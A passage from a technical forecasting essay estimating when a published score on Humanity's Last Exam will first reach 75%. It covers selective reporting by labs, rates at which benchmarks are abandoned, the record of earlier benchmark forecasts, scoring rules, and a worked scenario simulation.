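Labs can also shorten the lag by announcing scores before releasing the model, as OpenAI did with o3. Announcing scores takes much less preparation than a public release, so a lab that fears a rival will claim a record first has good reason to announce them early.

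A lab can't publish a score before measuring it. If the lag is now six weeks, competition can shorten it by six weeks at most, while a long safety review could lengthen it by many months. A forecaster who is unsure about the future lag should therefore extend her range more on the late side than on the early side.

### Scores that labs leave out

Labs choose which benchmarks to show at a launch. OpenAI's choices over the past year suggest that it is losing interest in HLE.

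| Model | Date | HLE score from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 34.5%, or 36.6% for the Pro version |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | A dash in OpenAI's September comparison |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.2% with tools, none without tools in the launch table |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Not among the main launch graphs |

The April score comes from the list on There's An AI For That. OpenAI's September table compares six models and includes HLE scores only with tools, so readers couldn't have told from it whether GPT-6 Astra had reached 75% without tools.

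For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi lists nine benchmarks from the main graphs and adds that they are a selection, with more results in OpenAI's post. An HLE score could be among those, but OpenAI clearly didn't make it a selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with tests of professional work, science and coding, many of them reported with the cost per task. (One is called Agents' Last Exam, which has nothing to do with HLE's questions. A careless reader could easily mistake a score on it for a score on HLE.)

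Labs sometimes publish results on benchmarks where they trail competitors. In September OpenAI reported its 57.2% on HLE beside the scores of three Claude models, all more than six points higher. OpenAI probably chooses benchmarks based more on what it wants to sell than on where it wins. Companies that pay for AI agents care whether a model can build a spreadsheet, which HLE doesn't measure.

A lab has more reason to publish a record than an ordinary score, so a record is less likely to go unreported than the blanks in OpenAI's column suggest. A model with 75% on the original HLE would beat the current text-only record by more than 13 points, and most labs would want to publicize that. This incentive weakens as attention moves to HLE-Diamond, because a lab may not want to publish a lower score from an older test beside its HLE-Diamond score.

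If each new model that could reach 75% has a probability q of getting a published score, then on average (1 − q)/q such models arrive before the first one with a published score. If one arrives every 50 days, the typical wait between HLE records, this adds an average of 50 days when q is one half and 150 days when q is one quarter.

In practice q will probably fall as the test gets older. If q₁ is the chance of a published score for the first model that could reach the threshold, q₂ for the next and so on, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that any of them gets one is

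P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

If q starts at one half and halves with every new model, P is 71%. The first model contributes 50 points of that and the second another 12.5. Under these assumptions, if the first few models go untested, the score will probably never appear.

### Outside testers retire benchmarks too

Independent testers can report scores that labs don't. OpenAI published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that score and a second one, 62.7%, from the foundation's standard test software.

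These testers have limited time and money, though, and they also drop benchmarks. Artificial Analysis now lists 14 legacy evaluations, compared with nine in its current index. The legacy list includes saturated tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but also the original HLE. Artificial Analysis replaced several of these tests, including HLE, with a newer version or a refined subset of the same test. Testers can therefore drop a benchmark long before models have saturated it.

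Benchmark indexes can change versions quickly. OpenAI's launch post of 3 September used version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, but version 5.0 had replaced it by late October.

Labs rarely stop reporting a benchmark entirely. OpenAI still included GPQA Diamond scores for all six models in its September table, although the benchmark was already saturated. HLE's questions are public, so anyone with access to a model and enough money can run them. But the running example accepts only four kinds of source, and accepting more would make it more likely that one of them eventually reports the score.

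### The chance that anyone ever reports the threshold

To put numbers on the competing risk of abandonment, let r(t) be the monthly rate at which the first report arrives while accepted sources still run the test, and a(t) the monthly rate at which they all give it up. The probability of ever seeing a report is

P = ∫₀^∞ r(t) × exp(−∫₀^t (r(u) + a(u)) du) dt

The exponential is the chance that neither event has happened by time t. Multiplying it by r(t) gives the rate at which reports arrive at that moment, and the outer integral adds up all the moments. If both rates are constant, this simplifies to

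P = r / (r + a)

and the probability of a report within t months is

P(t) = r / (r + a) × (1 − e^(−(r + a)t))

The comparison with earlier benchmarks gave a rate r of 0.12 per month, which is a rough estimate but enough to show how much abandonment matters. In the last column, the report is instead assumed to be due in exactly six months, about when the fit with a ceiling of 85% predicts it. The chance that the test is still in use then is e^(−6a).

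| Abandonment rate a, per month | Half of such tests abandoned after | Report within a year | Report ever | Report if due in exactly six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 23 months | 67% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.06 | 12 months | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.12 | 6 months | 47% | 50% | 49% |
| 0.24 | 3 months | 33% | 33% | 24% |

A forecaster who ignores abandonment would say 76% for the next year. At a rate of 0.06, the right answer is 59%.

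For HLE, 0.06 seems a reasonable middle value. Artificial Analysis has moved the original test to its legacy list and OpenAI has stopped featuring it, which suggests a higher rate. But the rate could be lower, because Scale AI's leaderboard for the full set was still up in November and labs kept reporting GPQA Diamond after it was saturated. The sources are also likely to copy each other, so the rate could rise suddenly once a few of them switch to HLE-Diamond and the others have less reason to keep running the old test.

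Abandonment also complicates the usual practice of forecasting a median date. With r at 0.12 and no abandonment, the median wait is 5.8 months. With a at 0.06 it rises to 7.7 months, and once a reaches 0.12 there is no median date, because the chance of a report never reaches 50%. But when a report does come, the median wait at a = 0.06 is only 3.9 months, since the report has to arrive before everyone stops running the test. A forecaster who gives a date for the first 75% on HLE should therefore say whether the date assumes that somebody reports the score, and give the probability of such a report separately.

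## How earlier benchmark forecasts turned out

People have published forecasts of benchmark scores since at least 2021, and many of the target dates have now passed. Nearly all of these forecasts predict the best score on a fixed date, so a forecaster using them to estimate when a lab will first report 75% on HLE has to convert errors in points into errors in months.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

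At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the best scores on five benchmarks as of 31 December 2025. Between 30 November and 20 January, 421 people responded (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). A year later, Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Record given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
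|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points high |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points low |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 low |

RE-Bench has its own scale, on which an expert's reference solution scores 1. The four forecasts of percentage scores were off by 10 percentage points on average.

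The overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it combined one group's forecasts that were too low with another's that were too high. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 24%, while earlier models had scored 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterward. An analyst writing for Epoch had expected more than 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable, and now attributes this partly to reading too much into o3. Epoch's later review suggests these expectations were also too high because faulty problems limited the maximum score to about 57%.

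Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* did worse despite having ten more months of information. In late October 2025, they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and only a 9% chance to a score between 40% and 45%, where the result fell. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, 22 forecasters had a central estimate of 42.4% for the same question. An earlier version of the Manifold market grouped all scores from 30% to 100% into its top range because its author had not expected scores to get that high.

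The forecasting error on Cybench is more relevant to HLE because it came partly from a wrong guess about what labs would publish. Many respondents expected labs to withhold high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny, but the labs published them. Other respondents said the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from the trend in scores.

The organisers had also given respondents an outdated Cybench record of 35%. Binksmith and colleagues admit that the organisers did not know the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. If respondents had added the rise they predicted, in logits, to 45% instead of 35%, their median forecast would have been 71%, so the outdated record could account for nearly half of the miss. Respondents also discounted too much for the chance that labs would hide Cybench results. A forecaster who discounts for the chance that labs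 will lose interest in publishing HLE scores is making the same kind of guess.

On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores climb quickly through the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast the level where they expected saturation, around 90%. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and therefore doubted that faulty questions had held scores near 80%. OpenAI's auditors have since found a higher share of faulty problems. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

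AI Digest's respondents came mostly from X and AI Digest's own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later forecast the benchmark scores about as accurately, so respondents' long-term views did not help identify the better forecasters.

The organisers repeated the survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited answers until 25 January, and those forecasts run to the end of the year. In mid-January Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reported that by early March she thought this clearly too conservative.

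### Contests from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Its forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two vision benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, where the record was 6.9%, and the result was 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did.

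Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, when the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) places these results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, well within the range he expected. He ranks the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although he had calculated that combining two published methods would already give about 74%.

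Steinhardt also split the gain he expected on MATH into sources, such as better prompts and more mathematical training data, and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total. The record rose by 19 points. He had forgotten that the next models would train on more data of every kind, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. GPT-4's developers, for example, used less specialised mathematics data than Google had. His list was mostly right, but he had expected only some of the improvements on it to happen.

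A track record can look better than it is if its forecasts were made shortly before the result was published, or afterwards. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a median forecast of 86.6% for MMLU and a result of 86.4%. But GPT-4's score had been public since March 2023, and the median may include forecasts updated after that. A commenter on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* cites a Metaculus median of 83%, apparently from earlier. One participant in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before it was published.

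The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant field and the others *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
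|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the 38 resolved questions, neither individual forecasters nor the group's median beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical forecaster. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, such as the price of hydrogen, which suits such an algorithm. These results support starting from a fitted curve and departing from it only with a strong case.

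The institute's newer panel of experts has also been too cautious. In late 2025 its median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The standard error of such a score is 12 points, so it is an imprecise measure of the model's ability. But the experts were forecasting the best published score, so the 33% counts even if luck raised it.

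Forecasters don't always underestimate progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 older questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimate it, and the SWE-bench forecast was too high. Two of the worst underestimates, on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, started from scores below 10%, a range where past scores are a poor guide to the next year. The record on HLE is now above that range, so a forecaster has less reason to choose an earlier date to correct for underestimation.

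### Forecasts about HLE

When HLE was new, Phan and colleagues wrote that "it is plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of 2025, according to Live Science. No model did so without tools by then. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5%, and Google had reported 41.0% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a model not included in the record series. The first score above 50% without tools came on 7 April 2026, fourteen weeks after the end of 2025.

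With tools, the result was close. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% in July 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% five weeks after the deadline. Sup AI scored 52.15% by the deadline, but it may not count because it combines several labs' models. Nobody can judge the remark's accuracy, with or without tools, because "plausible" could mean a probability of 20% or 60%.

A bolder claim appeared in 2026, when Briefly's *AI is just one year away from beating 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, a summary of a Mail Online story, reported that developers think a perfect score is imminent. At the time, Gemini had scored 45.9% and Claude 34.2%. One of the people in the story says only that they could get there "pretty quickly" if they cared about nothing else in life, which isn't a forecast. Because the answer key contains errors, a model with a perfect score would probably have memorised the key.

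In a tiny Manifold market, traders bet on the date when a model would first reach 95%. In July 2025, prices implied an 8% chance before 2027, 49% before 2029 and 100% before 2035. The last figure had to be 100% because traders could not choose a later date or "never". If the ceiling is below 95%, "never" would have been the best answer, barring a leak.

### Whether gains on one task are predictable

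*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that recent progress on a task gives no information about the next step. For each task within MMLU and BIG-Bench, the post compared the gain from a small version of DeepMind's Gopher to a medium one with the gain from the medium version to the largest. The correlation across tasks was about zero. For Google's PaLM, the gains in one step explained 4% of the variation in the next.

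Critics replied that many of these tasks have only about 100 questions, so a score can be off by 5 points by chance. They also objected to using percentages instead of logits, and to drawing a law from single pairs of models. The chart shows only one jump from one model to another, no matter how many tasks it contains.

The author redid part of the analysis in logits and again found no correlation. The author also argued that noise alone should produce a negative correlation. That is correct, because a lucky score for the medium model inflates the gain before it and shrinks the gain after it. But it weakens the original conclusion. Suppose each task improves at its own steady pace, let v be the variance of the true gains across tasks, and let w be the variance of the noise in one score. The correlation between successive gains is then

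(v − w) / (v + 2w)

which is zero when v equals w. With 5 points of noise, tasks whose true gains differ by a standard deviation of 5 points would show no correlation at all, although their progress is partly predictable. One commenter made the same point without the formula. The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel in every data set, which is fair, so the dispute remains open for single tasks.

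The argument is weaker for a whole benchmark. HLE's total score covers more than a hundred subjects and has about 1 point of noise. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast MMLU's total score well a year ahead, when its individual tasks looked unpredictable. The argument is still a reason not to forecast HLE subject by subject.

### A score on a date and a date for a score

The MATH result of 50.3% came out on 30 June 2022, the day Steinhardt's questions resolved. Hypermind's forecast of 12.7% was 38 points too low. If the questions had resolved a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high.

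Judging the same forecast by dates gives a different result again. A prediction that the record would pass 12.7% around 30 June 2022 would have been exactly right. But the Hypermind forecasters also expected 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, which implies that the record would first reach 50% in spring 2025, about three years later than it did.

When the record score rises smoothly, a forecaster can convert an error in points into an error in months by dividing it by the monthly pace. At HLE's pace of about 2 points a month, the average miss of 10 points in the AI Digest survey corresponds to five months. This conversion doesn't work near a jump in the score. Also, the score on a question's closing date must be between 0% and 100%, but the first report of a given score has no latest possible date and may never come.

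People don't necessarily give consistent answers when asked what score a model will have by a given date and when a model will reach a given score. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert answered 2030 when asked directly. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, which also leads to September 2027, but answered 2028.

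The experts may expect progress to slow down after 2026, or they may be more cautious when a question asks for a date. To check her own forecast for this caution, a forecaster can write down the best score she expects on HLE by each of several dates, and the chance that it will be 75% or more, before she settles on a date for 75%. If those chances don't match her distribution of dates, she has to change one or the other.

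### Scoring a date forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probabilities she believes.

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. For a continuous distribution of dates with density f, she scores ln f(T) if the report comes at time T. If there is still no report when scoring takes place at time h, she scores

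ln(1 − F(h))

where F(h) is the probability she gave to a report by then. This is how the log score deals with a censored observation, and the probability of "never" is part of 1 − F(h).

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) also takes account of distance:

CRPS = ∫₀ʰ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

Here H(t) is 0 before the report and 1 from then on, so it stays at 0 if there is no report by h. The result is in months, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the result is the number of months she was off by, as long as the forecast date and the report date both fall before h.

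Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who want to predict the first 75% on HLE.

| First report | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | 35% | 70% |
| July to December 2027 | 25% | 15% |
| Later or never | 40% | 15% |

The next table scores them at the end of 2027. It approximates the CRPS from their probabilities at the end of June and December.

| What happens | Ana's log score | Ben's log score | Ana's CRPS | Ben's CRPS |
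|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report in the first half | −1.05 | −0.36 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Report in the second half | −1.39 | −1.90 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| No report by the end of 2027 | −0.92 | −1.90 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

Ben gets the same log score for a report in the second half as for no report, because he gave each a 15% chance. His CRPS is more than twice as high for no report, because that outcome is further from what he expected. The CRPS therefore suits date forecasts better when being a month late is much less serious than being a year late. The log score is a better test of whether a forecaster left enough probability for surprises.

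Neither rule works if unresolved questions are left out, because forecasters would then score best by putting no probability on "never". Ben's worst result would also be dropped. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* analyses only the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. That choice is natural, but it can distort results for questions about dates. The running example has no closing date, so scoring it requires fixing h in advance. If every accepted source stops using the original HLE before h, the forecast still gets the score for no report.

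The log score can heavily penalize forecasters for giving the actual outcome a low probability. Manifold's traders put 9% on the correct range for FrontierMath, which would have scored −2.41, while an even split over the six ranges would have scored −1.79. On the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' average score is −1.55 and the superforecasters' is −2.60.

Four outcomes are far too few to rank forecasters. In late 2024, Metaculus used log scoring to compare ten professional forecasters with the best AI bots. The professionals scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 122 questions. The outcome of one HLE forecast will be very weak evidence of how good the method behind it is.

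### How wide a new forecast should be

Respondents to the AI Digest survey could add an 80% interval to each forecast. They gave 684 valid intervals for the five benchmarks, and 81% of these contained the result, which is very good. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Because all the intervals were for the same five outcomes, they are weaker evidence than 684 separate tests. Only 58% of the intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the result.

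To apply these errors to a predicted date, the forecaster can compare how fast scores rose with how fast people expected them to rise, measuring both in logits. Progress twice as fast as she assumed would halve the wait.

| Forecast | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual speed ÷ forecast speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
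| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| MATH, Hypermind, 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 3.9 |
| MMLU, Hypermind, 2023 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 4.7 |

The four forecasts for 2025 were typically off by a factor of 1.5 (the root mean square error on a log scale). If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, an 80% interval for the wait runs from the central estimate divided by 1.7 to the central estimate times 1.7. Including the Hypermind forecasts raises that factor to 3.2, but they were the least accurate in Steinhardt's comparison.

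A factor of two seems a sensible compromise for HLE. Its scores are in the middle of the range and follow a trend that can be extended, but six forecasts from two projects are too few to justify a smaller factor. The factor applies to the time since the last known score, where the extrapolation starts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% in September 2026, a little over eight months before the central date of about 1 June 2027, which assumes a ceiling of 85%. Halving that interval gives late January 2027, and doubling it gives February 2028. This range assumes that one of the accepted sources publishes a score.

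A forecaster who bases the width of her interval on her own doubts may make it too narrow. For the best MATH score in 2024, Steinhardt and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had almost the same median, about 80%. The experts gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%, and Steinhardt gave a 5% chance of one above 97.5%. A year later, the Metaculus crowd put those chances at 15% and 7%. Steinhardt thinks most novices underestimate how wide such an interval has to be.

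## A complete forecast worked through with numbers

On 1 December 2026 the record on HLE's text-only questions is still Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4%. To estimate when an accepted source will first publish a score of 75%, a forecaster can simulate many possible futures, each with its own score ceiling, pace of progress and release dates. The forecast is the spread of publication dates across these futures.

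### The steps

1. Draw a ceiling c for HLE.
2. Draw a growth rate k, the number of logits that new models gain per month on the scale ln(y/(c − y)).
3. Draw the release dates of the coming contenders (models strong enough to have a chance at the record) and the date on which the accepted sources stop running the original test.
4. Draw each model's deviation from the trend and convert the result into a score.
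5. For each model that scores at least 75%, decide whether an accepted source publishes the score in the accepted setting.
6. Record the date of the first published score at or above 75%. If there is none within three years, record "no report".
7. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the dates.

Pimpale and colleagues also used 10,000 repetitions to get a range of dates for their three agent benchmarks, but they resampled their data instead of drawing each input separately. They fixed the ceiling at 100% for the two benchmarks scored in percent, so their range leaves out the uncertainty in step 1.

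### The inputs

**Ceiling.** The forecaster assigns a 30% probability to a ceiling of 90%, 35% to a ceiling of 85%, and 25% to a ceiling of 80%. The remaining 10% goes to a ceiling below 75%, in which case no lab ever reports the score. The organisers' audit of the answer key supports the two higher values, and HLE-Verified supports the lower ones.

**Growth rate.** The six text-only scores since April 2025 give a growth rate of 0.118 logits a month if the ceiling is 90%, 0.125 if it is 85% and 0.135 if it is 80%. The forecaster multiplies the rate by a random factor with a median of 1 and an 80% interval from 0.6 to 1.7, which is the spread of the errors in the AI Digest forecasts for 2025. Using the wider factor of two would count some errors twice, because steps 1 and 4 already allow for a wrong ceiling and for unusually good or bad models.

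The fast end of that range is plausible. METR estimates, in a figure thezvi quotes, that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 is more cautious and finds no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. Faster research also may not raise HLE scores in proportion, and recent scores already reflect part of any speedup.

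**Release dates.** Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and the one for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. This list omits Claude Opus 5, which didn't set a record. The gaps are 84, 21 and 48 days, and their average of 51 is close to the median of 50 days between HLE records. The forecaster draws each future gap from 20 to 80 days, with every length equally likely, and counts the first from 9 November.

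**Deviation from the trend.** Five frontier models from the first half of 2026 show how far a new model's score can be from the trend line, which here assumes a ceiling of 85%. R&D World (2026) lists the scores for GPT-5.5 and the two Mythos models.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend that day | Deviation (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | 56.8% | 48.4% | +0.42 |
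| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 46.9% | 49.2% | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 41.4% | 49.8% | −0.40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 59.0% | 53.7% | +0.28 |

The typical deviation is 0.3 logits, or about 2.6 points when the score is near 75%. The forecaster draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation. The curve may be slightly too wide because GPT-5.5 was never close to the record and the table compares labs' full-set scores with a text-only trend.

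If a model reaches 75% while the accepted sources still run the test, the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of a qualifying published score. This input has the least evidence behind it. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* covers most of the evaluations that Anthropic reported for that model, and the original HLE isn't one of those it covers. Scale AI still ranks models, but its *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) reserves the text-only table for models that can't read images. A frontier model therefore gets a full-set score there and needs 78.5% to qualify. With a ceiling of 85%, reaching 78.5% takes almost four months longer than reaching 75%.

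Outside testers may also get a lower score than the lab does. Scale AI measured 36.20% for Claude Opus 4.7, more than ten points below Anthropic's own figure. Some testers decline to run a model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions. HLE doesn't have that problem because its questions are public. A lab would also want to advertise a record of 75%, so the forecaster doesn't go below one half.

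**Abandonment.** The accepted sources all give up the original HLE at the middle rate from before, 0.06 a month.

### One draw by hand

Suppose the computer draws a ceiling of 85% and a speed factor of 1.2, so k is 0.150 logits a month. It also draws February 2028 as the date when the sources stop running the test. The trend starts from Opus 5.5's score, which is ln(61.4/23.6) = 0.956 on this scale. The threshold is ln(75/10) = 2.015.

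The computer draws a gap of 58 days, which puts the next contender on 6 January 2027, 3.48 months after Opus 5.5. The trend has reached 0.956 + 0.150 × 3.48 = 1.478 by then. The model's deviation is −0.20, so it lands at 1.278. Converting back,

y = 85% × e^1.278 / (1 + e^1.278) = 66.5%

which is a new record but too low.

Another contender comes out 31 days later, on 6 February. The trend is at 1.631, the model's deviation is +0.45, and its score is 75.6%. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to decide whether anyone publishes that score. It draws 0.81, which is above 0.5, so nobody does.

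On 11 April a model with a deviation of −0.10 scores 73.4%. On 28 May the trend is 2.178, and a model with a deviation of +0.05 scores 76.7%. This time the random number is 0.32, so an accepted source publishes the score, and the simulation records 28 May 2027. In this simulated future, a model had already reached 75% almost four months earlier.

### The scenario table

The figures from here on come from a scenario table worked out by hand, not from 10,000 random draws. The table replaces the range of speed factors with three values, 0.6, 1 and 1.7, weighted 30%, 40% and 30%, which is a common way to approximate a bell curve. It also assumes that new contenders arrive exactly every 50 days, starting on 29 December 2026.

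The remaining draws need no computer. If pᵢ is the chance that contender i scores at least 75%, q the chance of publication and uᵢ the number of months from 1 December to its release, then the chance that it provides the first report is

e^(−0.06uᵢ) × q × pᵢ × Π (1 − q × pⱼ)

where the product runs over all earlier contenders. The exponential is the chance that the sources still run the test.

| Ceiling | Speed factor | Weight | Trend reaches 75% | Report within three years |
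|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 9% | January 2027 | 78% |
| 90% | 1 | 12% | April 2027 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 9% | September 2027 | 55% |
| 85% | 1.7 | 10.5% | February 2027 | 75% |
| 85% | 1 | 14% | June 2027 | 62% |
| 85% | 0.6 | 10.5% | November 2027 | 48% |
| 80% | 1.7 | 7.5% | April 2027 | 68% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% | August 2027 | 53% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 7.5% | April 2028 | 36% |
| Below 75% | any | 10% | never | 0% |

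The weighted average of the last column is 55%, so the chance of no report by 1 December 2029 is 45%. To get dates, the forecaster adds up the chances release by release and spreads each release's chance over the 50 days around it.

| | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a report comes | mid-February 2027 | end of June 2027 | late January 2028 |
| Counting "no report" as later than any date | late March 2027 | February 2028 | none |

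The two medians are more than seven months apart. The later one, which includes the chance of no report, would not exist if the total chance of a report, now only slightly above 50%, fell by five percentage points. A forecaster who has to name a single date should give the end of June 2027 and add that it assumes a report.

Most of the 45% comes from the chance that the accepted sources abandon the test. If they never did, the chance of a report would be about 90%, and the remaining 10% would be the chance that the ceiling is below 75%.

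### Adding the capability index and the earlier benchmarks

The capability index implies an earlier date than HLE's own scores do. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 173.4 on Epoch AI's index and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is second at 169.8, according to thezvi. GPT-6.2 Astra has since caught up with Fable, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 75% requires an index of 172.5, and Fable 5.2 would already be expected to score about 76%. Refitting to the same two models (o3-mini and GPT-5) with a ceiling of 85% gives a slope of 0.097 and a difficulty of 157.8. A score of 75% then requires an index of 178.7, and Fable 5.2's expected score is 70%. The trend in HLE scores gives 65% for the day of Fable 5.2's release. A model that can score 75% may therefore already exist, but its score on the old questions could remain unpublished.

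The gap between 70% and 65% is 0.35 logits at this ceiling. For an index-based version, the forecaster raises every upcoming contender by 0.3 logits and leaves the rest of the scenario table unchanged. For the version based on earlier benchmarks, she uses their rate of 0.12 reports a month and the same abandonment rate.

| Method | Weight | Report by end of June 2027 | By end of 2027 | Within three years |
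|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario table | 50% | 28% | 48% | 55% |
| Capability index | 30% | 43% | 59% | 62% |
| Earlier benchmarks | 20% | 48% | 60% | 67% |
| Weighted average | | 36% | 54% | 59% |

She averages probabilities instead of dates because the outcome "never" has no date. If a report comes, the combined median is late May 2027, about five weeks earlier than in the scenario table, with a 10th percentile of mid-January 2027 and a 90th percentile of late December 2027. The chance of no report within three years is 41%.

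The weights are a judgement. The scenario table gets the most weight because it uses scores on the benchmark itself and is the only method that starts from the observed record. The earlier benchmarks get the least because their rate comes from three finished cases and doesn't account for HLE's faulty answer key or for models whose scores go unpublished.

The index gets a middle weight because its recent record is mixed. In their two-step forecast, Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench by January 2026. The best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%. AI Digest's respondents missed the same two results by similar amounts, so the extra step didn't clearly help. A forecaster who trusts the index more could swap its weight with the scenario table's, which raises the chance of a report by the end of June from 36% to 39%.

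The three rows aren't independent, because they all use HLE's recent scores somewhere and share one guess about abandonment.

### Which input matters most

To see which input matters most, the forecaster changes one input at a time in the scenario table and holds the rest fixed. The medians assume that a lab eventually reports the score.

| Input | Change | Median date | Shift | Report within three years |
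|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 1.7 to 0.6 times the fit | mid-April to late November 2027 | 7.3 months | 67% to 42% |
| Ceiling | 90% to 80% | late May to early September 2027 | 3.6 months | 67% to 52% |
| Release frequency | every 25 to every 100 days | mid-May to late August 2027 | 3.3 months | 60% to 47% |
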